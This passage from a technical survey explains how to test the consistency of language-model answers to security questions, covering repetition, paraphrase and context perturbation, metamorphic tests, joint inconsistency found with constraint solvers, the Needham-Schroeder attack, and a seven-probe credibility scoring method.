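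The first answer is closer to the truth, since the server has to prove its identity with a certificate during the handshake. The second also contradicts itself, because it later lists protection against tampering. But the user learns from either answer that a fraudulent site can have HTTPS too, so the contradiction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to type in a password, though it matters a lot to someone relying on the claim about what HTTPS guarantees.

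Other differences were omissions. When asked for the usual file permissions in Linux, Gemini 3.1 gave the same defaults in two answers but added stricter settings for private data in only one. The longer answer entails the shorter one but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions gives the pair a lower score even though the answers don't conflict. An evaluator should record omissions separately from contradictions. With TLS 1.3, an answer that leaves out psk_ke may only be incomplete, but one that denies the exception is false.

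### Stable answers that were out of date

In an earlier study, *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a less reassuring kind of stability. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini on questions from the help pages of banks, security firms, government agencies and similar organisations. Before the main evaluation, they checked whether asking each question once would be enough.

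The researchers asked three models seven questions, five times each. Two researchers judged the answers mostly similar in 20 of the 21 combinations of question and model. For rewordings, they collected 274 candidates from Google's search suggestions. A similarity program cut these to 157, and the researchers read those and kept 42 rewordings of ten questions. Across the three models, they compared 126 pairs of answers and rated 2 as completely similar, 110 as mostly similar and 14 as insufficiently similar. They considered the answers stable enough to ask every other question only once.

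Then they graded 900 answers from GPT-4. Only 73% were fully accurate, and 415 of the 900 were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct. All three models recommended using complicated passwords and changing them regularly, advice that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already dropped. They also recommended trusting websites that use HTTPS. According to Llama 3, HTTPS and a lock icon show a site to be "secure and legitimate", a misconception that both of the 2026 answers reject. Repeating these questions would mostly have produced the same outdated advice.

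The three security studies applied different tests, which may be why they seem to disagree about how stable language models are. Patwardhan and colleagues compared the text itself and required 80% of pairs to pass. Prakash and colleagues relied on human readers, who could call two answers "mostly similar" despite some differences. Kim and colleagues looked only at the sentences relevant to a checklist and required an average just over one half. The split of seven answers against three would fail the 80% rule. The models also belong to different generations, and Prakash and colleagues used only 17 questions in their stability check, so the figures do not show whether models have become more consistent over time.

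### Do automatic scores match human judgement?

The result depends heavily on the test for sameness, so that test needs checking against human readers. Wu, Lin and colleagues did this with 2,976 people in the United States. Three small open models gave ten answers to each of 100 prompts. Half of the prompts were questions about a short story, and half came from real chatbot users. Each participant rated the similarity of five pairs of answers on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

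They then compared these ratings with four automatic measures using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best measure reached a correlation of 0.75 over all pairs. For the Llama model, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.91 on the story questions but only 0.60 to 0.70 on the prompts from real users, which are closer to what a security evaluator would ask. Combining all the answers to a prompt into a single score raised the best existing measure's correlation to 0.81. The researchers also built a new score from the probabilities a model assigns to each word. It did about equally well, but an evaluator who sees only a chat window has no access to those probabilities.

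Human ratings are also an imperfect standard for security. The participants were members of the public, and the researchers left out coding questions because raters might lack the background for them. Many such raters would probably find the two answers about HTTPS nearly identical, since both say the site may not be safe. In their own check of 50 pairs of answers, Kim and colleagues found that entailment matched the judgement of researchers in the field better than two other automatic measures did.

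Omer Akgul, who co-wrote both papers, turns their findings into advice for security teams in *The Case for LLM Consistency Metrics in Cybersecurity (and Beyond)*. He recommends collecting several answers for every decision, discarding those with low consistency or passing them to a human analyst, and comparing the consistency scores with human judgement from time to time, especially after changing models. He warns against treating consistency as the only sign of reliability.

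### Finding the unstable sentence

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method that checks an answer sentence by sentence, so it can show which parts may be unreliable, which a single score for the whole answer can't do. It generates further answers to the same prompt and checks how well they support each sentence of the original. It needs no database of facts and no access to the model's internals.

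An evaluator might ask a chatbot several times to explain the TLS 1.3 handshake and get eight sentences each time. If seven of them stay the same but the one about when each key is deleted changes every time, the evaluator would look up that one first.

*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists the ways the developers tried to compare the texts: word sequences, questions and answers, entailment, and asking a language model whether the texts agree. Asking a language model worked best but took a lot of computing. The test material was 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly short biographies, so the results are weak evidence of how well the methods work on technical explanations. A sentence can also contain both a true and a false statement, and a single score for the sentence doesn't distinguish between them.

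### Adding unrelated context

Asking the same question again may not disturb a model enough to reveal that it is unsure, so Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a harmless sentence before the question. The sentence must be on the same general topic, add something new and not hint at the answer. For instance, before a question about a singer's record, they remarked that artists can release records at any point in their careers. Before asking about forward secrecy, an evaluator could remark that many organisations keep records of their network traffic.

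The researchers collected 30 answers to the plain question and 30 to the same question with added sentences, then compared the two distributions of answers. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), is 1 minus the distance between the distributions and ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose 24 of 30 plain answers are "yes" and 6 are "no", but with the added sentences the split is 15 to 15. The share of "yes" drops from 0.8 to 0.5. If the distance is the difference between these shares, it is 0.3, and C3 is 0.7. The researchers used a more elaborate distance that can also handle long texts.

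Under this definition, a model that answers "yes" half the time in both conditions gets a C3 of 1 because its answers show no shift, although it is clearly guessing. The evaluator should therefore also check how well the plain answers agree with one another.

To see whether the score tracks accuracy, the researchers tested 16 models on six standard benchmarks. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5.

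| Benchmark | Model states its confidence | Reworded question | Repeated question | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (program code) | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
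| MMLU (high-school statistics) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Asking a model to state its confidence worked no better than guessing. C3 did best on every benchmark, but its lead over plain repetition was never more than 0.08, and no method worked well on statistics questions. Repetition did slightly better than C3 on FActScore under a different measure, which focuses on finding wrong answers. C3 also uses 60 answers per question, whereas Kumar and colleagues asked each question three to five times.

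Rewording did slightly worse than repetition throughout. The researchers suspect that the language models writing the paraphrases sometimes change the question's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct. Prakash and colleagues kept only 42 of 274 candidate rewordings, which suggests that someone should read paraphrases before using them. A small change in wording is enough to alter a security question, since "the server's key" could mean its signing key or a session key.

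None of the six benchmarks is about security. The researchers also found questions that the models answered consistently but incorrectly, and they caution that a high score does not guarantee a true answer.

### Checking known relations between answers

All the methods so far test whether an answer stays the same. An evaluator can also change a question in a way that should change the answer predictably, and check whether it does. Software engineers use this idea, called *metamorphic testing*, on programs whose correct output they don't know.

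Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a metamorphic relation as R_i(x₁, …, x_n) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(x_n)), where f is the model and x₁ to x_n are inputs. If the inputs satisfy the relation R_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_o. For a paraphrase, this means that if two questions have the same meaning, their answers must too.

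A more demanding relation for the TLS example uses two opposite questions, "Does every TLS 1.3 mode have forward secrecy?" and "Does any TLS 1.3 mode lack forward secrecy?" The evaluator can tell from the wording alone that one answer must be "yes" and the other "no". A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will answer "yes" to both and fail, even if it gives the same answers every time. The test won't catch a model that consistently treats the false claim as true, because that model will answer "yes" and then "no".

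Cho and colleagues collected 191 such relations from 44 papers and programmed 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using four tasks that included answering questions and judging entailment. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a description of a man did not settle whether he was performing, but after a rewording it answered that the description did.

On average, 18% of the tests raised an alarm, but the rate ranged from 0 to 80% depending on the type of test. The highest rate came from swapping the two things in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, after which the model should report the opposite relation. This test also gave few false alarms, and the researchers recommend it. An evaluator could adapt it by asking whether psk_dhe_ke protects more past traffic than psk_ke after the PSK leaks, then asking again with the two modes swapped.

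False alarms are the main weakness. The researchers checked a sample of 937 alarms by hand, and only about 60% pointed to a real fault. Most of the false ones occurred because a program cannot always change a sentence without changing what follows from it, or tell whether two free-text answers agree. Using a language model to rewrite the inputs did not remove the problem. An alarm is therefore a reason to read both questions and both answers before counting it against the claim.

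The software is open source and includes 36 relations, and *LLMORPH* (2026) invites others to add more. The existing relations cover general language tasks, so an evaluator who wants to test claims about protocols would have to write relations between the protocols' modes, keys and attackers.

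## Why answers that each look right can fail together

Metamorphic relations test answers against a rule that the evaluator chose in advance. Answers can also conflict in ways nobody planned for, because an explanation of one thing usually implies claims about several others. To find these conflicts, an evaluator has to list what each answer implies and check whether everything on the list can be true at once.

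### Contradictions between two answers

Khan and Prithula's VECTOR7 includes a check of this kind. The check extracts the commitments from each answer, then compares every pair of answers that contain commitments. It looks for three kinds of conflict, shown here with TLS examples.

| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | One answer limits a resumption ticket to 7 days, another to 30. |
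| Incompatible provenance | One answer cites a published audit, another says that no public evidence can exist. |
| Commitment drift | "Session key" means the key that encrypts traffic in one answer and the key stored for resumption in another. |

They rank direct contradiction as most severe and drift as least severe, and downgrade the passes involved, as the next section explains. But an evaluator should look for drift first, because two answers that use a term in different senses may seem to conflict or agree when they don't.

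An evaluator also needs to know the conditions each statement assumes, because statements that look contradictory can both be correct. "Either side may reuse a key share" is correct for the 2018 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, and "Neither side may reuse a key share" is correct for the 2026 edition. The evaluator can record each statement with the version, the mode, the key that leaks and the time of the leak, and leave blank whatever the answer didn't specify.

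Most of the difficulty comes from what the answers leave unstated. "TLS 1.3 has forward secrecy" is a general rule, and "psk_ke lacks forward secrecy" is an exception to it. The two conflict only if the first means that every TLS 1.3 mode has forward secrecy. People often state rules loosely, and someone who says that shops close on Sundays and later mentions one that opens hasn't changed their mind.

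The wording often doesn't settle which was meant, so the evaluator should ask a follow-up such as "Does that hold for every mode, including resumed sessions?" If the reply is yes, the two answers contradict each other. If it is no, the evaluator adds the missing condition to the rule and records an omission, since a user who relied on the original sentence would still have been misled. Without the follow-up, a generous evaluator can explain away every conflict of this kind, while a strict one will treat any loose wording as a contradiction.

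### How well models spot contradictions

A second model can compare the answers, with varying success. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures whether models detect conflicts between pieces of evidence. GPT-5.4-mini found 90% of the conflicts in the paper's test collection and correctly identified 96% of the cases that had none. The share of conflicts it found ranged from 82% to 97%, depending on where the questions came from.

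Song, Son and Lee (2025) point out in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* that even a low rate of false alarms adds up over many comparisons. Answers to seven probes form 21 pairs. If a detector wrongly flags 4% of compatible pairs and its errors are independent, more than half of such scans will produce at least one false alarm. Someone therefore has to read the flagged pairs before counting them against the claim.

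Smaller open models do much worse when the contradiction is part of a chain of logical steps. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five small models trained to follow instructions detected no contradictions, and two larger ones detected almost none. The researchers suggest that these models mostly kept completing the chain instead of looking for an inconsistency. Models trained to reason before answering did better, but the best, gpt-oss:20b, reached only 72.5% (95% confidence interval: 57% to 84%).

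### Three statements that cannot all be true

Some conflicts don't show up in any pair. Suppose a chatbot describes a company's servers in three separate answers:

- (A) Every connection in this deployment has forward secrecy, even if the stored resumption keys leak.
- (B) Returning clients resume with a pre-shared key only.
- (C) In that mode, anyone who has the stored key and the recorded messages can compute the traffic keys.

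A and B could both be true if the mode in B protected past traffic, but C would then be false. A and C could both be true if no client used that mode. B and C could both be true if resumed connections lacked forward secrecy.

A, B and C cannot all be true. By B, a returning client's connection uses only the pre-shared key. By C, a thief who recorded that connection and later steals the key can compute the traffic keys, and so read the recording. But by A, the same thief cannot read it. The argument needs at least one client to have returned, because otherwise B doesn't apply to any actual connection.

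For that one connection, only two facts matter, so there are four possibilities:

| Uses only the pre-shared key? | Stays secret after the leak? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | True | False |
| Yes | No | False | True | True |
| No | Yes | True | False | True |
| No | No | False | False | True |

Each of the first three rows makes a different pair of statements true, but no row makes all three true. This is a *joint inconsistency*, a set of statements that cannot all be true although every pair can be.

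Khan and Prithula designed their check to catch answers that are individually correct but inconsistent as a whole. Because it compares only pairs, it can miss this case. A model comparing A and B might still object to them because it knows C from its training. That could work for a public protocol like TLS, but not for a product whose design is secret.

A majority vote over repeated answers can even create the problem. Suppose three fresh sessions give the answers in the first three rows. Each session is consistent, but A, B and C each win by two votes to one, so the majority answers form an impossible set. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, warn about this effect of voting on each question separately.

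Checking groups of three doesn't solve the problem in general. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that sets of claims can be inconsistent at any size even when every pair is compatible. For any N of at least 3, its construction takes N items and N − 1 labels and states, for each pair of items, that their labels differ. For four servers that share three signing keys, this gives six statements such as "servers 1 and 2 use different keys". Any two can be true together, and so can any five, because dropping one statement lets the two servers it names share a key. All six together would require a fourth key.

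An evaluator with seven answers doesn't have to check all 120 groups of two or more for contradictions. If any group is contradictory, the full set is too, so one reliable check of the full set is enough to detect the problem.

### How a constraint solver finds the conflict

A *constraint solver* is a program that takes statements in logical notation and searches for a way to make them all true. In the example, let p stand for "this connection uses only the pre-shared key" and s for "this connection stays secret after the leak". Then A becomes s, B becomes p, and C becomes "if p, then not s". The solver finds no way to make all three true and reports that the set is *unsatisfiable*.

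Many solvers can also return an *unsatisfiable core*, a group of statements within the set that conflict on their own. The core is minimal if removing any one statement resolves the conflict. An evaluator can find a minimal core by removing each statement in turn and testing the rest, putting the statement back only if the rest no longer conflict. With A, B, C and four unrelated answers about certificates, this takes seven tests and leaves A, B and C.

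The core identifies the statements to examine, but one of them may be mistranslated. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), which uses minimal cores to help models correct their logical notation, allows that a core may result from either a translation error or a real conflict. If the chatbot had said that connections "normally" have forward secrecy and the translator dropped that word, the translation would have caused the conflict. The evaluator should compare each formula in the core with the original sentence.

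If a solver finds a set of statements satisfiable, this proves only that they can all be true together. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes how to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The user enters the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If the solver reports "unsatisfiable", the conclusion follows, because the premises cannot all be true while it is false.

An evaluator can use this to choose the next question. Suppose the chatbot has given answers A and C but hasn't yet said how clients resume. A and C are compatible, so a simple consistency check passes. But if the evaluator gives the solver C and the opposite of A, it finds a possible counterexample, a connection that uses only the pre-shared key. The evaluator can then ask whether any client in the deployment connects that way.

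#### From BeliefBank to current systems

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) used a solver to correct a question-answering model's beliefs about 85 animals and plants. They weighted each answer by the model's confidence in it, and also gave weights to general rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The solver then labelled each statement true or false so as to minimize the total weight of the answers and rules it violated.

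This raised the F1 score for accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8 and the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5% to 96.0%. But the solver sometimes made a correct answer wrong. For example, the model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because several weak rules, such as those about having tails and catching mice, together outweighed that answer.

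People had to collect BeliefBank's rules by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, a system that instead uses an entailment model to estimate how each pair of answers is related. On BeliefBank's questions, ConCoRD raised one question-answering model's F1 score from 0.831 to 0.914.

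In their main example, a model says that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. ConCoRD compares answers in pairs, so it can detect a conflict between the first and last answers only if the entailment model has learned that birds have feet. For A, B and C, the entailment model would likewise need to have learned how the resumption mode works.

Salla and colleagues check a language model's full set of answers for conflicts. The model translates its own answers into logic, and a solver runs after each answer. If the solver finds a conflict, the system asks the model to revise as few answers as possible. The researchers tested this on 390 cases, including scheduling and access control, each with five to eight related questions. The share of cases whose answers could all be true together rose from 56% to 94%.

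Accuracy on individual questions changed little, so the repaired answers were more consistent but not much more correct. The paper is also unclear about how the researchers checked the correct answers. It reports that solvers verified all of them, but later states that solvers checked only 50 cases and that the rest relied on agreement among human annotators.

The model could also answer "unknown", and a model that always did so would be perfectly consistent because it would never commit to anything. The researchers checked that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. An evaluator should also watch for a rise in noncommittal answers, since vague answers don't contradict one another.

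Repairing contradictions is useful for a system that has to produce a coherent answer, but it can mislead an evaluator because it removes evidence about the claim. An evaluator should keep the original answers and use the solver only to find contradictions.

#### Asking a language model about the whole set

An evaluator who can't write logical notation can ask a language model whether a list of statements can all be true. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested this with 380 contradictory descriptions of a fictional map. For example, A might be north of B, B north of C and C north of A. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and o4-mini in 99%.

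Longer lists of ordinary sentences are harder, even for newer models. He and colleagues gave models about 30 claims and asked for the largest consistent group. On claims drawn from Wikipedia revisions, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept. It kept 97% when the researchers had it judge smaller groups to locate each conflict and removed only enough claims to resolve the conflicts.

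Judging each half of the list separately wouldn't work, because A might be in one half and B and C in the other. The method therefore checks each part together with the rest of the list as it narrows the search. On another collection, where the conflicts were often simpler, asking Opus 4.6 once worked slightly better than this method. The large improvement on the Wikipedia claims doesn't show how well the method finds joint inconsistencies, because all the conflicts planted there were between two statements.

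### Checks for answers that nobody can grade

Consistency checks are most useful when no one knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for models that may know more than their testers. Their checks have the same form as the metamorphic relations in the previous section. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which.

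One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. People can't reliably grade its evaluation of a position, but even a beginner knows that rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible. Leela scores positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Across 200,000 positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

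The researchers also ran a search that repeatedly modified positions to maximize the discrepancy. With a stronger setting of the program, the search found changes of more than 0.75 up to nine times as often as random testing did. This matters for security because attackers look for rare failures, which a handful of ordinary questions would probably miss.

They then asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The table shows how often the models' answers violated each rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

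| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule connects four probabilities: those of A, B, A given B, and B given A. It requires that P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A). Suppose a model gives 30% for A, 30% for B, 50% for A given B, and 30% for B given A. Any three of these numbers are compatible, but the two sides of the equation are 0.15 and 0.09, so at least one number is wrong.

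GPT-4 did by far the worst on Bayes' rule, but part of the gap comes from the scoring, so the result may overstate how hard joint conflicts are to avoid. The researchers scored this rule by taking the square root of the difference between the products, so a difference of just over 0.04 exceeded the threshold of 0.2. For the first two rules, the probabilities themselves had to be off by more than 0.2.

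Passing one check is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When GPT-4 was instructed to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations when questions were reworded rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adjusts a forecaster's probabilities to satisfy chosen checks. After this adjustment, passing the same checks is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are right.

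Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail to a suspect but approved it after the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Similarly, giving an attacker more information can't make a system safer. Suppose a chatbot says that a thief with the pre-shared key can read a recorded session, but that a thief with both the pre-shared key and the signing key cannot. An evaluator who knows nothing about TLS can tell that at least one answer is wrong, because the second thief can ignore the signing key.

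### Why security claims are prone to joint failures

A security guarantee covers every run of a protocol, every combination of sessions and every move the attacker is allowed to make, but a chatbot's explanation usually covers one run between two honest parties. Each sentence in the explanation can be correct while the guarantee fails in a run that the explanation leaves out.

The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol is the classic example. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published it in 1978 to let two users, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message for them, and a private key that only they can use to decrypt it. Once Alice and Bob have each other's public keys, they exchange three messages:

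1. Alice sends Bob a new random number, Na, and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends Alice Na and a new random number of his own, Nb, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends Nb back to Bob, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so when Alice gets Na back, she concludes that Bob has replied. Only Alice can decrypt the second message, so when Bob gets Nb back, he concludes that Alice is talking to him.

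In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that Bob's conclusion can be wrong. His attack requires Alice to start a session with a dishonest user, Mallory, who uses it to pose as Alice in another session with Bob.

| Step | Sender and recipient | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Mallory | Na and Alice's name | Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | Na and Alice's name | Bob |
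| 3 | Bob to "Alice", intercepted by Mallory | Na and Nb | Alice |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice | The message from step 3, unchanged | Alice |
| 5 | Alice to Mallory | Nb | Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | Nb | Bob |

Mallory can't decrypt Bob's message in step 3 and doesn't need to. Alice is waiting for a reply from Mallory that contains Na, and the forwarded message looks exactly like one. She decrypts it and sends Nb to Mallory, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both secret numbers. If Bob were a bank that accepted the two numbers as proof of identity, Mallory could order a transfer from Alice's account.

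Nobody has broken the encryption, and both Alice and Bob have followed the protocol. Suppose a chatbot explains the protocol in four answers. It says that only Alice can decrypt the second message, that getting Nb back proves Alice took part, that Alice sends Nb only to the user she started the session with, and that Bob therefore knows Alice is talking to him. The first three are true. The fourth follows only if Alice started her session with Bob, although it seems to follow from the first three alone.

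Lowe's repair was to add Bob's name to the second message. In the attack, Alice would then expect Mallory's name, find Bob's and stop.

A solver given only the four answers would find no conflict, because they can all be true if Alice talks only to Bob. To find the attack, it would also need the protocol's rules and the assumption that a user may be dishonest, and it would have to search through combinations of sessions. Two runs of three messages each can interleave in 20 orders, and three runs in 1,680, even before an attacker changes anything. Protocol analysis tools such as Tamarin, which a later section covers, do this kind of search. An evaluator with only a chat window can at least ask whether a user may have several sessions open at once, and what happens if one of the partners is dishonest.

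### When spot checks can certify a whole

In some mathematical settings, a few random checks are usually enough to catch a false claim. In a multi-prover proof, which Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced in 1988, a verifier asks two provers related questions, chosen at random, and compares their answers. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate afterwards, so neither knows what the other was asked. The verifier designs the questions so that no strategy is likely to convince it of a false statement.

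The Blum-Luby-Rubinfeld test shows how local checks can reveal a global fault. It applies to a function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. The function is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every x and y, with each bit added modulo 2. The tester picks x and y at random and checks whether this equation holds. If f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, each check fails with a probability of at least 10%. The chance that 50 independent checks all pass is then at most about 0.5%.

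Like separated provers, fresh sessions have no access to each other's questions. But ordinary answers lack the mathematical structure that forces a serious fault to show up in many places, so no theorem guarantees that a false claim about forward secrecy will contradict a fixed share of a model's other answers. The claim may conflict only with a single sentence about psk_ke, which the model will never produce unless someone asks the right question.

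## Turning probe results into a verdict

After the questioning, an evaluator has seven marks, seven or more answers and perhaps some conflicts between answers. Someone deciding whether to rely on the claim needs a single verdict. Khan and Prithula use two algorithms to produce one. The first lowers marks where answers contradict each other. The second computes scores from the resulting marks and returns "credible", "not credible" or "inconclusive".

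In both, v(c,p) is the mark that claim c received on probe p, where p runs from 1 to 7. The mark is 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, I for inconclusive and S for skipped.

### Lowering marks where answers conflict

The first algorithm has five steps:

1. Copy the marks. The corrected marks, ṽ(c,p), start out equal to v(c,p).
2. List the commitments in each answer. Probes whose answers contain at least one go into a set called P_commit, unless the evaluator skipped them.
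3. Compare every pair of probes in P_commit, up to 21 in all. If two answers conflict, add the pair to a list, K(c), and note the most severe form of conflict found so far.
4. Take every probe that appears in K(c). If its mark is a pass, change it to inconclusive. Leave all other marks alone.
5. Set a consistency flag, κ(c), to 1 if K(c) is empty and to 0 otherwise.

An inconclusive answer takes part in the comparison too, since it may still contain a definition or a number that clashes with another answer.

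When two passing answers conflict, both lose their pass because the evaluator doesn't know which one is wrong. A fail stays a fail because it already counts against the claim. The algorithm records whether a conflict is a direct contradiction, incompatible provenance or commitment drift, but it applies the same penalty to all three, so using "session key" in two senses is penalized as heavily as giving opposite answers.

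### The scores and the decision

Each probe has a weight, w(t,p), which may depend on the type of claim, t. Weights cannot be negative, and the seven must add up to 1, so equal weights are 1/7 each. The second algorithm computes four scores from the corrected marks:

- Pass mass: CPM(c) = the sum of w(t,p) over all probes with ṽ(c,p) = 1.
- Coverage: CCM(c) = the sum of w(t,p) over all probes with ṽ(c,p) = 1 or 0.
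- Strength: CES(c) = CPM(c) / CCM(c), provided that coverage is above 0.
- Entropy: CEE(c) = −CES(c) · log(CES(c) + ε) − (1 − CES(c)) · log(1 − CES(c) + ε), where ε is a tiny number that avoids taking the logarithm of 0.

Strength is the share of clear outcomes that were passes. Entropy is 0 when all clear outcomes agree and highest when there are equal numbers of passes and fails.

The decision then follows a fixed order:

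1. If coverage is below 0.60, the verdict is "inconclusive".
2. Otherwise, if strength is below 0.75, the verdict is "not credible".
3. Otherwise the claim is provisionally "credible". An optional last test changes this to "inconclusive" if entropy exceeds a threshold, which Khan and Prithula set near the entropy of an 80/20 split between passes and fails.

The coverage test comes first to catch a "thin pass". If a claim passes two probes and the evaluator skips the other five, its strength is 1, but its coverage is only 2/7, or 0.286.

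They prefer this to what they call arbitrary "3 of 7" rules, which break down when some probes don't apply. With equal weights, though, their procedure is also a counting rule. Coverage of 0.60 requires five clear outcomes, because four give only 0.571. With five or more, strength is at least 4/5 after one fail and at most 5/7 after two. So a claim is credible if it has at least five clear outcomes and at most one fail. The only case in doubt is four passes and one fail, which is exactly an 80/20 split.

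### The TLS 1.2 claim

Kumar and colleagues applied the method, with equal weights, to the false claim that TLS 1.2 servers using RSA key exchange are safe against later decryption.

| Probe | Mark before the comparison | Mark after it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Pass | Pass |
| Circumstances | Fail | Fail |
| Task | Fail | Fail |
| Rewording | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Context | Fail | Fail |
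| Evidence | Fail | Fail |
| Self-audit | Pass | Inconclusive |
| **Strength** | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| **Coverage** | 6/7 = 0.86 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The verdict is "not credible" in both columns, so here the comparison changed the scores but not the outcome.

The correct answer, which named the lack of forward secrecy as the main limitation, lost its pass. It conflicts with the misleading "one might assume" remark, but that remark had already failed, so only the correct answer's verdict could get worse.

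The marks in this example also measure different things. Three of the answers imply that a stolen key exposes past sessions, yet the context answer was marked a fail, the rewording answer inconclusive and the self-audit answer a pass. The self-audit answer passed because its caveat was accurate, even though the caveat refutes the claim. If the evaluator had marked every answer by whether it was sound, the circumstances probe would be the only fail, strength would be 6/7, and this false claim would be rated credible before the comparison. Counting the misleading remark as a contradiction of the last five answers would then cut coverage to 2/7 and make the verdict inconclusive.

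It would be safer to record two marks for each answer, one for whether the answer is sound and one for whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Only the second should count toward the scores.

### What a contradiction does to the verdict

Suppose a claim passes all seven probes, but two of the answers contradict each other, so at least one is false. Both results become inconclusive, which leaves five passes and no fails. Strength is 5/5, coverage is 5/7 and entropy is 0, so the verdict is still "credible".

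A second contradiction, between two other answers, leaves only three of the seven answers passing, so coverage drops to 3/7, or 0.43, and the verdict becomes "inconclusive". If all seven answers contradicted one another, coverage would be 0, but the verdict would still be "inconclusive".

The second algorithm never uses the consistency flag, so the flag doesn't help. Contradictions affect the verdict only by removing passes, and if there are no fails, removing passes cannot lower strength below 1, so a contradiction alone can't make a claim "not credible". With unequal weights, a contradiction can change the verdict on a claim that also has a fail. If the failed probe weighs 0.20 and the two contradictory passes together weigh 0.25, strength falls from 0.80 to 0.55/0.75, or 0.73, which is below the threshold.

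Contradictions are evidence against a claim, but they can soften its verdict. A claim with three passes, three fails and one inconclusive mark has a strength of 0.50 and coverage of 6/7, so it is "not credible". If two of the passes contradict failed answers, they become inconclusive, coverage drops to 4/7, and the verdict changes to "inconclusive". Two claims in the trial had these marks, and Kumar and colleagues reported both as "not credible" anyway.

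They also list a score called "CSR", with a threshold of 0.9, but don't define it. All twenty published values equal the share of passes that survived the comparison. For the TLS 1.2 claim, one of two survived, which gives 0.5. No claim can have more than seven passes, so losing even one brings the score to 6/7 or lower, which is below the threshold. The CSR test could therefore have made up for the unused flag, but every claim that failed it in the trial also fell short on strength, so the results don't show whether it influenced any verdict.

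### What entropy adds

An entropy limit adds very little to the strength test, because entropy depends only on strength. Among claims that pass the strength test, higher entropy means lower strength, so setting the limit at an 80/20 split is the same as requiring a strength of 0.80 for "credible" and calling anything from 0.75 up to 0.80 inconclusive. With equal weights and enough coverage, no claim can score between those two values. Four passes and one fail give a strength of exactly 0.80, where the verdict depends on how the evaluator rounds the threshold.

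The two papers also measure entropy in different units. Khan and Prithula's examples use natural logarithms, which put the 80/20 split at 0.500. Kumar and colleagues use base 2, which gives 0.722 bits for the same split. One of Khan and Prithula's examples has a strength of 0.75 and an entropy of 0.562. That is above the 0.500 limit, but someone who compared it with 0.722 would conclude that the claim was stable.

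In the trial, the entropy threshold was 0.85 bits for nineteen of the twenty claims. A claim with a strength of 0.75 or more has an entropy of at most 0.811 bits, so the last test could not have changed the verdict on any of those nineteen.

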